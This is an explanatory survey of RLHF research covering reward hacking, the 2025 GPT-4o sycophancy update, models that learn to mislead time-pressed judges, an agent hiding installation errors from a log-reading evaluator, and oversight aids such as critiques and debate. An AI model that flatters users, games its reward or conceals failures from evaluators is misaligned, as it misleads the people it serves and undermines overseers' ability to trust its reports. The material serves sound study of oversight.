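*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar limits at ByteDance with models of about 25 and 150 billion parameters. Adding five million new prompts to the existing one million did not improve performance. Test scores peaked after about 3,500 steps and then declined.

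The researchers traced much of the problem to the reward model, a generative model that writes its verdict as text instead of producing a number from a special final layer. It compared each of the policy's answers with a reference answer and rated the policy's answer as better for about 90% of the new prompts. The researchers read the high-scoring answers and found that many were worse than the references and contained patterns that inflated the score. This reward hacking was more common and more severe in answers with higher scores.

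They then kept only the lowest-scoring tenth of the new prompts, where there was less hacking and more left to learn. They also trained on coding and maths first, because tests and known answers are harder to exploit. Together, these changes beat ordinary RLHF by 1.1 points on one of their test sets. So choosing prompts carefully helped more than adding millions of them, but the gain was small.

### Why a more accurate judge can train a worse model

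Reward models that reason before deciding make fewer mistakes on fixed test sets. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested whether such models also train better policies for creative writing, where no automatic check exists. They trained a 32-billion-parameter gold model on pairs of Reddit stories ranked by readers' votes, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then used the gold model to label data for smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters.

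Some judges gave only a verdict, and others wrote out their reasoning first. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often. The researchers then trained policies with an online form of DPO, in which the current policy writes two stories and the judge chooses between them. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the gold model rated the policy trained with the verdict-only judge higher.

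When the judge and the policy had 4 billion parameters each, the policy trained by the verdict-only judge reached a peak rating of 961. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by step 460. At that step, a policy whose judge had no special training was rated 542, so the more accurate judge eventually produced a worse policy. Some partly trained reasoning judges also produced better policies than the fully trained ones.

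This is probably because the accuracy test used stories written by people, while the judges had to compare stories written by a policy that kept changing. Two judges that agree equally well with the gold model on ordinary stories can differ greatly on the strange ones that optimisation produces. A developer who picks a reward model by its score on a fixed benchmark could therefore pick the wrong one.

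The result does not show that reasoning itself makes a judge worse, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently, one with supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning. The gold model gave verdicts without reasoning, which may have favoured judges that did the same, and a smaller follow-up with a different evaluator was inconclusive. Making the judge larger is a safer choice. A 4-billion-parameter policy kept improving as its verdict-only judge grew, even beyond the policy's own size, though size helped reasoning judges less consistently.

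### Collecting new comparisons each round

Developers usually fix an outdated reward model by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback. Meta later trained successive versions of Llama 2's chat model on new batches of comparisons.

The formula for reinforcement learning gives an optimistic estimate of the benefit. Gao and colleagues assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If k rounds each cover an equal part of a total distance d, the gold score is

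R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

In the earlier example, one long round to the peak gave a gold score of 1.48. Four rounds over the same total distance would each add 0.88, for a total of 3.53. The policy never moves far from the answers that the latest reward model learned from, so it avoids most of the decline. New rounds do not remove the error that comes from random noise in the reward model.

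*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) simulated repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank as the reward models improved, but the gains began to level off after three rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable approach, though it gave the policy less freedom to improve and requires repeating the reinforcement learning from the beginning each time.

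Loss of variety in a model's answers also limits what later rounds can achieve, and fresh labels do not restore that variety. Shen, Liu and colleagues saw their model's answers become steadily less varied during training.

Repeated labelling also raises the cost. At the illustrative rates used earlier, three rounds of 33,000 rankings would cost about $250,000 with generalists or $10 million with specialists, and the larger sum exceeds the reported training cost of DeepSeek-V3. Several rounds are still far cheaper than a new base model for everyday tasks, but that advantage can disappear for specialist work, especially if the third round adds little.

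### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A company with a popular chatbot has another source of fresh feedback, because its users react to the current model every day for free. OpenAI used such reactions in an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began releasing the update on 24 April 2025. It made the model more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

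In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It gave more detail on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

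Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. User ratings probably amplified the shift because they can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

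Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI gave their reaction more weight than the testers' doubts and released the update, a decision it later called wrong.

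The trial was a poor check because it had the same weakness as the training. If users give agreeable answers a thumbs-up, they will probably also prefer an agreeable model in a trial. InstructGPT's test with new labellers also had this weakness.

OpenAI finished the release on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April it had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The correction was quick and easy because OpenAI still had the earlier model, but preventing a repeat required new tests. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and would block a release over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good.

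*GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who helped develop InstructGPT, as saying that "including thumbs up data at all is risky" because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

### Meta's experiment with user reactions

A study at Meta isolated the effect that OpenAI could only estimate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that differed only in the weight given to a reward for user reactions. The reaction was a heart, called a Love Reaction, which users of Meta's chatbot add to only about one message in 1,000. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart, and combined it with two others for helpfulness and safety.

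Before training against the reward model, Meta tested it on ten earlier models that had not been optimised for hearts. Its average score correlated at 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts from real users. Users who gave more hearts on their first day were also slightly more likely to be active a week or two later.

Meta then gave each of the three new versions to a random group of users, with a million prompts per version:

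| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The weights for helpfulness and safety were 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Hearts rose 28%, but from a low base of about 100 per 100,000 messages to 128. Helpfulness and safety scores both fell. The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on expert labellers' comparisons, so they only estimate the loss of helpfulness.

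The trained models became more cheerful, used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. They also said goodbye more often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason and repeated its goodbye at every turn. The reward model had learned a real pattern in users' behaviour, but saying goodbye earlier does not make a conversation better.

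This is overoptimisation with real users. The reward model ranked ordinary models accurately but became less reliable once a policy was trained against it. Hearts, the measured outcome, kept rising, so a company that tracked only hearts would have chosen the version with the worst side effects.

Training each version took 256 GPUs one or two days, or about 6,000 to 12,000 GPU-hours, and the reactions required no paid labellers, so a company can afford to repeat this kind of feedback as often as it likes. Han and colleagues limited the damage by comparing several weights and preferred the moderate version. They also suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer already scores highly for helpfulness, so that a friendly tone cannot make up for a worse answer, but they left this for later work.

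## How accurately people judge outputs as tasks get harder

The users who tapped hearts in Meta's trial were reacting to a conversation and had no reason to check it. Paid labellers have instructions and time to judge, so their choices should be a better guide to quality, though how much better depends on the task. Almost anyone can see whether a simulated robot has landed a backflip, but few people could tell within a few minutes whether a long contract protects their client. The judgement claim depends on how far accuracy falls as outputs get longer and more technical, and on whether more labels can correct the remaining mistakes.

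### Errors that cancel out and errors that add up

Suppose that one of two answers is better and that each labeller picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Among n labellers, the right votes lead the wrong ones by n(2p − 1) on average. When p is near one half, chance moves that lead up or down by about √n. The majority is reliable only if the expected lead is large compared with this variation, so the number of labels needed grows roughly as

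1 / (2p − 1)².

This comes to 4 when p is 0.75 and 100 when p is 0.55, so labellers who are right 55% of the time have to supply about 25 times as many labels as those who are right 75% of the time. The ratio is slightly higher in an exact count, where a developer needs 9 labels at 75% accuracy and 269 at 55% for the majority to be right 95% of the time.

Labels as noisy as this are expensive but still usable. However, when each label is less than 50% likely to be right, buying more labels makes the majority more likely to be wrong and makes the wrong answer look more certain. For example, if each label has a 45% chance of being right, the majority of 9 labels is right 38% of the time and the majority of 269 only 5% of the time.

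A reward model also pools labels across comparisons it treats as similar. If labellers choose the better answer in 45% of many such comparisons, the Bradley-Terry formula fits best when the worse answer scores 0.2 higher. Reinforcement learning then magnifies that gap. With the KL coefficient β at 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's odds of giving the worse answer rather than the better one by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4.

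Labellers' average accuracy can hide a kind of mistake they usually miss. For example, labellers might judge 85% of ordinary comparisons correctly, but only 30% of those in which the worse answer contains a convincing mistake. If one comparison in 20 is of the second kind, their overall accuracy is still 82%. But a policy trained on their choices would make convincing mistakes more often, just as it exploits a reward model's other errors.

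### Why agreement is not accuracy

Most preference data has no answer key, so developers usually report how often labellers agree with one another. The figure for InstructGPT was about 73%. Ouyang and colleagues chose the labellers using a screening test, so careless recruitment probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

If two labellers have the same accuracy p and make independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

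p² + (1 − p)².

If labellers make errors independently and are right more often than not, agreement of 73% corresponds to an accuracy of 84%. Without independence, average accuracy could be anywhere from 13.5% to 86.5%. When two labellers disagree about which answer is better, one of them must be right, so the 27% of comparisons where they disagree add 13.5 points to average accuracy. The other 73% add between 0 points, if the labellers are always wrong when they agree, and 73 points, if they are always right.

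Labellers are unlikely to be near the bottom of that range on everyday requests, where most people recognise a useful reply. But a shared misconception raises agreement while lowering accuracy, so high agreement is most misleading on questions where people tend to make the same mistake. Low agreement isn't always a sign of error either, because some tasks have no right answer. For example, two people can reasonably prefer different advertising slogans.

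### The robot hand and other convincing mistakes

In 2017, OpenAI researchers tried to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by having people judge video clips of its attempts. The robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle. More labels would have reinforced the mistake, because nearly everyone watching from the same position would have made it. The researchers added lines to the scene to help people judge depth. This was a simple fix, but someone had to notice the problem first, which is much easier in a simulation that researchers can inspect than in a long technical document.

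A model can look right in many more ways when it writes text. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research on the shortcuts people take when judging answers. In 2023, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo studied people's approval of flawed answers written in an assertive style, and Sharma, Tong and colleagues studied approval of sycophantic ones. Other researchers found that people also approve flawed answers because they are long.

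These errors favour the same kind of answer each time, so they do not cancel out. Outside the laboratory, the preference for agreement probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025.

### An experiment with judges under time pressure

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF teaches models to exploit weaknesses like these. They chose two tasks with known answers so they could check whether people judged the outputs correctly.

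For the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model received a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, chose one of two answers and wrote an argument for it. For the programming task, a DeepSeek model of the same size wrote Python programs to solve algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for its problem, an average of 34 per problem.

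The researchers trained two versions of the reading model. One used a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on this kind of question. The other used a general reward model trained on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. There were too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model when its programs passed the two simplest tests. This was meant to imitate the people in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program.

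Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged the answers in the reading task. They could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run tests they wrote themselves. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

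| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In all three cases the judges approved more answers, but the share of correct answers barely changed.

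With the task-specific reward model, the judges' verdicts after training were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. If a developer had used verdicts this inaccurate for another round of training, adding more labels would have made the model worse.

RLHF had made the outputs harder to judge. Before RLHF, the reading model often made up irrelevant evidence, or began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards, it stuck to its answer and made up more plausible evidence. The judges worked about as hard as before. They used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model. On programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds after RLHF, compared with 540 before, and wrote slightly more tests.

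The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, so the judges relied more on their own tests. Some of its wrong programs passed all three to five tests a judge wrote, while wrong programs from the untrained model typically failed the first. In one case, the judge accepted a program from the trained model that passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clear layout made the mistake easy to find.

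Wen and colleagues also trained models with true correctness as the reward. These models became more accurate, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose far less. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused most of the effect.

### What a later check of the code found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the reading experiment had serious problems. They examined the published code and found that the reward models were not given the passage. A reward model could therefore score how plausible an argument sounded, but could not check it against the passage.

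The model in training saw very little of the passage either, because the code cut each one to 482 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of them lacked enough information to answer the questions. In most cases the model in training could only guess, and guesses with good arguments earned higher rewards. The code also cut off about a third of the prompts in the programming task.

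Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. This time they gave both models the full passage, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose. When they went back to the shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose.

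One of the original researchers defended leaving out the passage, arguing that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole text. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other ways to check an argument. They accept that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead, but question how strongly standard RLHF does so when trained labellers give the feedback.

The new check covers only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The evidence still shows that people with three or ten minutes accepted far more wrong answers when the answers came from the trained models. But the criticism weakens the claim that a normal RLHF pipeline produces such answers. When the model and the reward model both had the information they needed, giving correct answers was a good way to earn reward, and the model learned to do so.

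The faulty set-up does resemble one real situation, in which a question is too hard for both the model and its judge, so the judge can reward only persuasiveness. Even then, accuracy may not fall, since Llama 3.1's did not under the same handicap. Both studies used models far weaker than those of 2026, so neither gives a rate that a developer could apply today.

### When evaluators see only part of what happened

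Judges can also reward the wrong behaviour even when they reason correctly. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an AI agent that installs software while a person judges it from a log.

The agent first installs a graphics driver. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a package that needs the driver. If it tries, it can run the installation normally, so that the log records any failure, or add a command that hides error messages. If the installation succeeds, the log shows the success either way.

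Suppose the driver is worth 1 point to the user and a working copy of CUDA adds 10. A failed attempt subtracts 5 points, and hiding the failure subtracts 1 more. After a hidden failure, the log shows only the driver, as it would if the agent had stopped after the driver. An evaluator who considers both explanations equally likely averages 1 and −5 to get −2.

| What happened | True value | Value the evaluator estimates |
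|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error in the log | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 |

If the installation succeeds half of the time, normal logging is worth an average of 3.5 points, and the evaluator estimates its value correctly. Hiding errors is worth 3 points, but the evaluator estimates 4.5. RLHF would therefore teach the agent to hide its errors, and collecting more comparisons would not help. Normal logging would score higher only if the evaluator were more than 83% sure that a silent log meant a hidden failure.

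A more suspicious evaluator creates a different problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should install the driver and stop, which is worth 1 point. If the evaluator is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, it values stopping at −4.4 points. It values trying the installation with normal logging at −2.5, which is the true value. The agent therefore learns to try the installation, which is harmful on average, because the log shows the evaluator what happened.

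Lang and colleagues call it deceptive inflation when the agent conceals problems to make its results look better than they are, and overjustification when it wastes effort proving that it did well. They proved that the policy RLHF favours must show at least one of these faults if it is worse than the truly best policy and each course of events always produces the same observations. Better data collection cannot remove the problem, because the proof already assumes unlimited comparisons from an evaluator whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO has the same weakness.

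A developer could try to correct for what the evaluator cannot see. In four small simulations, Lang and colleagues built the evaluator's beliefs into the reward model. Ordinary RLHF failed in all four, while the corrected version found the best policy in three. The researchers attributed one of those successes to luck, because the feedback was also consistent with rewards that would have led to a worse policy. They also knew exactly what their simulated evaluator believed, which no developer knows about real labellers.

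Showing evaluators everything is a more direct solution, but they may not have time to read it all. A coding agent's log can run to thousands of lines, and an evaluator who skims it is little better off than one who never received it.

### What it takes to judge expert work

When outputs are professional documents, giving people enough time to judge them becomes a major cost. OpenAI's *GDPval* benchmark (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how large. It covers tasks from 44 occupations, including law, nursing and industrial engineering. Experts with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work. Other experts in the same occupation then ranked the results without being told whether a person or a model produced them.

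On the 220 tasks that OpenAI published, an expert took an average of 404 minutes per task, at a cost of $361. Judging a result for the first time took 109 minutes and cost $86, which is close to the $100 assumed earlier for a specialist's ranking. That is more than a thousand times as long as the three to five seconds a labeller needed for each comparison in the Atari experiments. Both costs are based on median wages for each occupation, which probably understate what such experienced people charge.

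The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, close to the 73% for InstructGPT's labellers. The tasks were very different, so the two figures do not show whether expertise made the judgements more accurate. But the experts were far from unanimous even after spending an hour or more judging. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses to human professionals, about 23% of their ratings favoured the model.

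*Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives another reason not to treat agreement as accuracy. Three small AI models judging similar tasks agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, slightly more than the human experts did, but this doesn't show that the small models were better judges.

GDPval's experts judged presentation as well as content. Claude Opus 4.1 had the best results, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons with human work, and stood out for its layout. GPT-5 was notable for accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. When the researchers gave it a prompt that was mostly about formatting and also told it to check its work thoroughly, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

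Clients care about layout, so these preferences are reasonable. But a reward model trained on such comparisons would learn to score outputs on what the experts noticed, and a badly drawn chart is easier to notice than a wrong assumption in a spreadsheet.

### How persuasive current models are

Even an expert with enough time may be misled if the model argues well. The largest recent test of how well models argue is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). It compared AI systems, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with unusually persuasive people.

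Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They had prepared for an average of eight paid hours and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something unrelated did. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

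The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information their messages contain. Their replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to similar lengths and speeds, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. In a separate experiment without those limits, the AI raised more than three times as much money for a charity as professional fundraisers did.

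None of this measures how often labellers make mistakes, because the policy questions had no answer key and changing one's mind after hearing new facts isn't necessarily an error. The researchers also told the AI to persuade, whereas a labeller usually compares two answers from a model that wasn't told to. If both answers are equally persuasive, their persuasiveness doesn't favour either one.

The way the AI won does carry over. A labeller with three minutes for each answer can't check several hundred words of specific claims, so a model that learns to supply more of them could gain approval without being right more often. Models can clearly do this, and the effect of RLHF will depend on whether labellers reward it. Limiting answers to a length labellers can check might help with short factual questions, but it would rule out the long documents that experts produce.

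Knowing more about the subject protected people only modestly. The AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among better-informed participants and 7.0 points among less informed ones. No one has run the same experiment with professional labellers, who know far more about their field than either group knew about these policies.

### Is judging easier than producing?

Supporters of human feedback can answer much of this by pointing out that judging an output is easier than producing one, as it was with the backflip. If that stays true as tasks get harder, people could keep supervising models that outperform them.

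The argument that judging an answer is easier than producing it works best when the answer contains everything needed to check it. Finding two numbers that multiply to give a very large one can be extremely hard, but checking a proposed pair takes one multiplication. GDPval supports a weaker form of the argument for office work, since judging the work took about 27% as long as producing it.

Judging saves less time if the developer needs reliable judgements. If GDPval's experts made independent errors and every comparison had a right answer, their 71% agreement would imply that each was right about 82% of the time. A majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, but three judgements take 327 minutes, or 81% of the time an expert needs to do the task. If the experts share some of their errors, the majority would be right less often.

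Patwardhan and colleagues found something similar when they estimated how much time models could save professionals. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts. But if an expert reviewed each result once and redid the task whenever the model's work was worse than a human's, the process was only 1.12 times as fast as working without the model. With GPT-4o, the process was slower than working alone, because the expert spent time reviewing and then usually had to do the task anyway.

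In Wen and colleagues' reading task, judging was hardly easier than answering. To be sure which answer was right, a judge had to find the relevant part of a long passage, which is most of the work of answering. The model's argument could point the judge to the right part or quote something misleading. Judging is harder still when the evidence doesn't exist yet, as with a ten-year forecast that an investor can write in an afternoon but nobody can check for ten years.

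Approving long work also takes more effort than rejecting it. One serious error is enough to reject a report, but approving it requires checking everything. Suppose a report makes 50 claims and the judge has time to check 10 at random. The judge has a 69% chance of finding at least one error if five claims are false, but only a 20% chance if one is. A better model makes fewer errors, so the same amount of checking catches a smaller share of its faulty reports. The reports are better on average, but the labels provide less information about how to improve them.

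Some tasks are easier to judge than others, and checking the work may not get easier as models get better at producing it. Before collecting labels at scale, a developer can measure how hard a task is to judge by giving judges some outputs with known errors and timing how long they take to find them.

### Which limits a developer can fix

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) separates problems that developers could solve within RLHF from those that RLHF cannot solve alone. Many of the errors described in this section belong to the first group. OpenAI fixed the robot hand by changing what people could see, and complete logs would remove the reason to hide a failed installation. Longer time limits and better-qualified judges should also help, and developers can estimate what they would cost.

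The fundamental limit is the point at which qualified people, with full information and as much time as anyone could reasonably pay for, still prefer the wrong answer more often than the right one. The available experiments do not show where that point is for current models. In one setting, Wen and colleagues' judges did prefer wrong answers more often, but they had only three minutes and were judging a model whose training gave it little chance to be right. GDPval's experts had enough time, but their accuracy could not be measured because there was no answer key. Finding the limit would require tasks as long and difficult as GDPval's, with answers known to the researchers but not to the judges.

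## Helping people judge: AI critiques, debate and AI feedback

AI models can help people judge outputs. A model that can write a long report can also look for errors in one, and a labeller given a list of suspected errors only has to check them. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people supervise work they could not judge accurately alone, mostly by giving them this kind of help. If the help improves as fast as the models in training, labels could stay accurate on tasks too hard for an unaided person, and the judgement claim would hold for longer.

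In his talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who managed this work at OpenAI, starts from the idea that judging work is easier than producing it. Judging an AI assistant's criticism of the work should be easier still, because the criticism points to one place in it. If the criticism is still too hard to check, another assistant can criticise it, so the person faces a smaller question at each step. The plan fails if the questions stop getting smaller, or if the assistance misleads people as often as it helps them.

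### Comparing assisted non-experts with experts

To test this kind of help, researchers need questions that the judges cannot answer alone but that someone else can. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) used sandwiching, a design Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than typical people but worse than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers compare the results with expert performance.

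The study used two multiple-choice tests. MMLU has exam questions up to professional level. QuALITY has questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and participants had only five minutes for each question. A separate group of five people took each test, and the results below cover four from each group. Participants answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, then 100 others without it.

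| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, weighted vote of four | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The weighted vote closed about half the gap between the model and the experts on MMLU, and 72% of it on QuALITY. Participants did this by asking the model whether each option was true, restarting the conversation so earlier answers could not influence later ones, and requesting quotations they could find in the story.

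The conditions were easier than in real oversight, because participants saw the correct answer after each question and could learn which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues also excluded one person from each group who had scored higher alone than the model, so the results describe only people the model could have helped. On MMLU, the assistant raised participants' average confidence from 54% to 80%, slightly more than it raised their accuracy. Even when the combined vote had the highest possible confidence, it was wrong 19% of the time.

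Sandwiching also needs experts who outperform the model, and Leike expects developers to run out of them. He proposes instead adding a flaw to an output and testing whether assisted judges prefer the original. The altered version only has to be probably worse than the original, so nobody needs to know how good the original was. The difficulty is making the added flaws resemble the mistakes that models make.

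### Critiques that point out possible errors

The simplest kind of help is a written list of possible flaws. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained models to criticise summaries that covered one aspect of a text. Labellers then looked for flaws in summaries, without help or with up to eight critiques from the model.

With help, they reported about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. To check that they weren't just accepting the model's suggestions, the researchers had other labellers write misleading summaries with a hard-to-spot flaw. Assisted labellers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted labellers. The labellers who wrote the summaries considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones.

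When people write more critiques and the share that are valid holds steady, the number of invalid critiques rises too. Valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. A developer who treats every critique as a real fault would therefore penalize more good work as well as more bad work.

Larger models wrote summaries that were harder to criticise, but their ability to criticise their own summaries improved faster, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. However, Saunders and colleagues also compared how well models could classify a summary as flawed with how well they could explain the flaw. They found no clear sign that the gap shrank with model size, so a critique may leave out information the model has that could help the judge.

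### CriticGPT and the cost of false alarms

OpenAI later used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model in the GPT-4 family, to find errors in code that ChatGPT had written (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). ChatGPT's labellers were already judging this kind of work.

Contractors edited the code to add a subtle bug and described it as if they had found it in a review. They checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though the researchers did not strictly enforce this. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code to provide the comparisons for RLHF. Having a known bug to look for made them agree more often about which critique was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse.

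CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than human reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience, who took around 50 minutes per example. On bugs ChatGPT had produced itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. They preferred critiques by people working with CriticGPT to those by people working alone 60% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) says the assisted reviewers outperformed the others 60% of the time, but that figure measures which written reviews contractors preferred, not how many bugs people caught.

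McAleese and colleagues estimated that ordinary ChatGPT training would need about 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT at finding planted bugs. This is the same kind of comparison as the compute-equivalent gain, and it suggests that brief training can greatly improve a specialised assistant. The estimate is a simple extrapolation, though, and the test bugs came from the same process as the training bugs.

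The critic also reported many more trivial or invented problems than people did. The two rates are linked, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. To control the balance, the researchers generated 28 critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus favours longer critiques. People working with CriticGPT deleted some of its comments, and the resulting reviews were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own but had fewer false alarms. Nobody knows which balance between thoroughness and false alarms would produce the best policy, since finding out would take a separate round of RLHF for each setting.

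CriticGPT also worked outside code. The researchers used it to check ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated flawless. When it reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer alongside the critique, and they lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. Some of that difference arises because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem.

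### Whether critiques make judges more accurate

Another of OpenAI's experiments measured accuracy directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running any code. CriticGPT's help improved their accuracy slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant, and Leike considered the result inconclusive.

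The researchers suspect that the critic was at a disadvantage. ChatGPT needed many attempts to solve problems this hard, whereas each critique came from a single attempt. Leike argues that, despite the disappointing result, a better pretrained model should make a stronger critic. It probably would, but it would also write solutions with subtler mistakes, so critics have to improve relative to the models they assess.

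OpenAI did not train a coding model on the assisted labels either. McAleese and colleagues assumed that labellers who find more bugs provide better training data, but noted that this might fail because critics can introduce consistent biases. If many labellers read the same mistaken critique, they may all make the same error, and extra labels will not cancel it out.

A different approach is to train models to produce work that is easier to check. Leike described an experiment that used three models on school maths problems. An honest model tried to solve each problem correctly, a sneaky one tried to write a convincing wrong solution, and a small verifier tried to tell them apart. The honest and sneaky models both earned reward for convincing the verifier.

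People then judged the honest model's solutions in 45 seconds each. As this training continued, people became faster and more accurate. When the researchers trained the model only to get correct answers, people became less accurate. However, the model trained to write checkable solutions solved fewer problems than it could have with ordinary reinforcement learning. Leike suggests letting the model reason freely before it writes a readable solution, but the experiment did not test this.

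### How debate is meant to help a judge

When a single model critiques an answer, no other model challenges its complaints, so the human judge has to decide whether each one is fair. In a debate, two models argue for opposite answers and each tries to expose the other's mistakes. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards the winning model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018), hoping that telling the truth would be the best strategy because a false claim is easier to attack than to defend.

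Debate could greatly reduce how much a judge has to check. A judge with time to check only a few of a long report's claims will probably miss a single false one. An opponent who can find the false claim has a reason to point it out, and the judge then has to check only that claim. On a larger question, if each claim rests on ten smaller ones and the debaters dispute one of the ten at every level, they narrow 1,000 claims to one after three levels.

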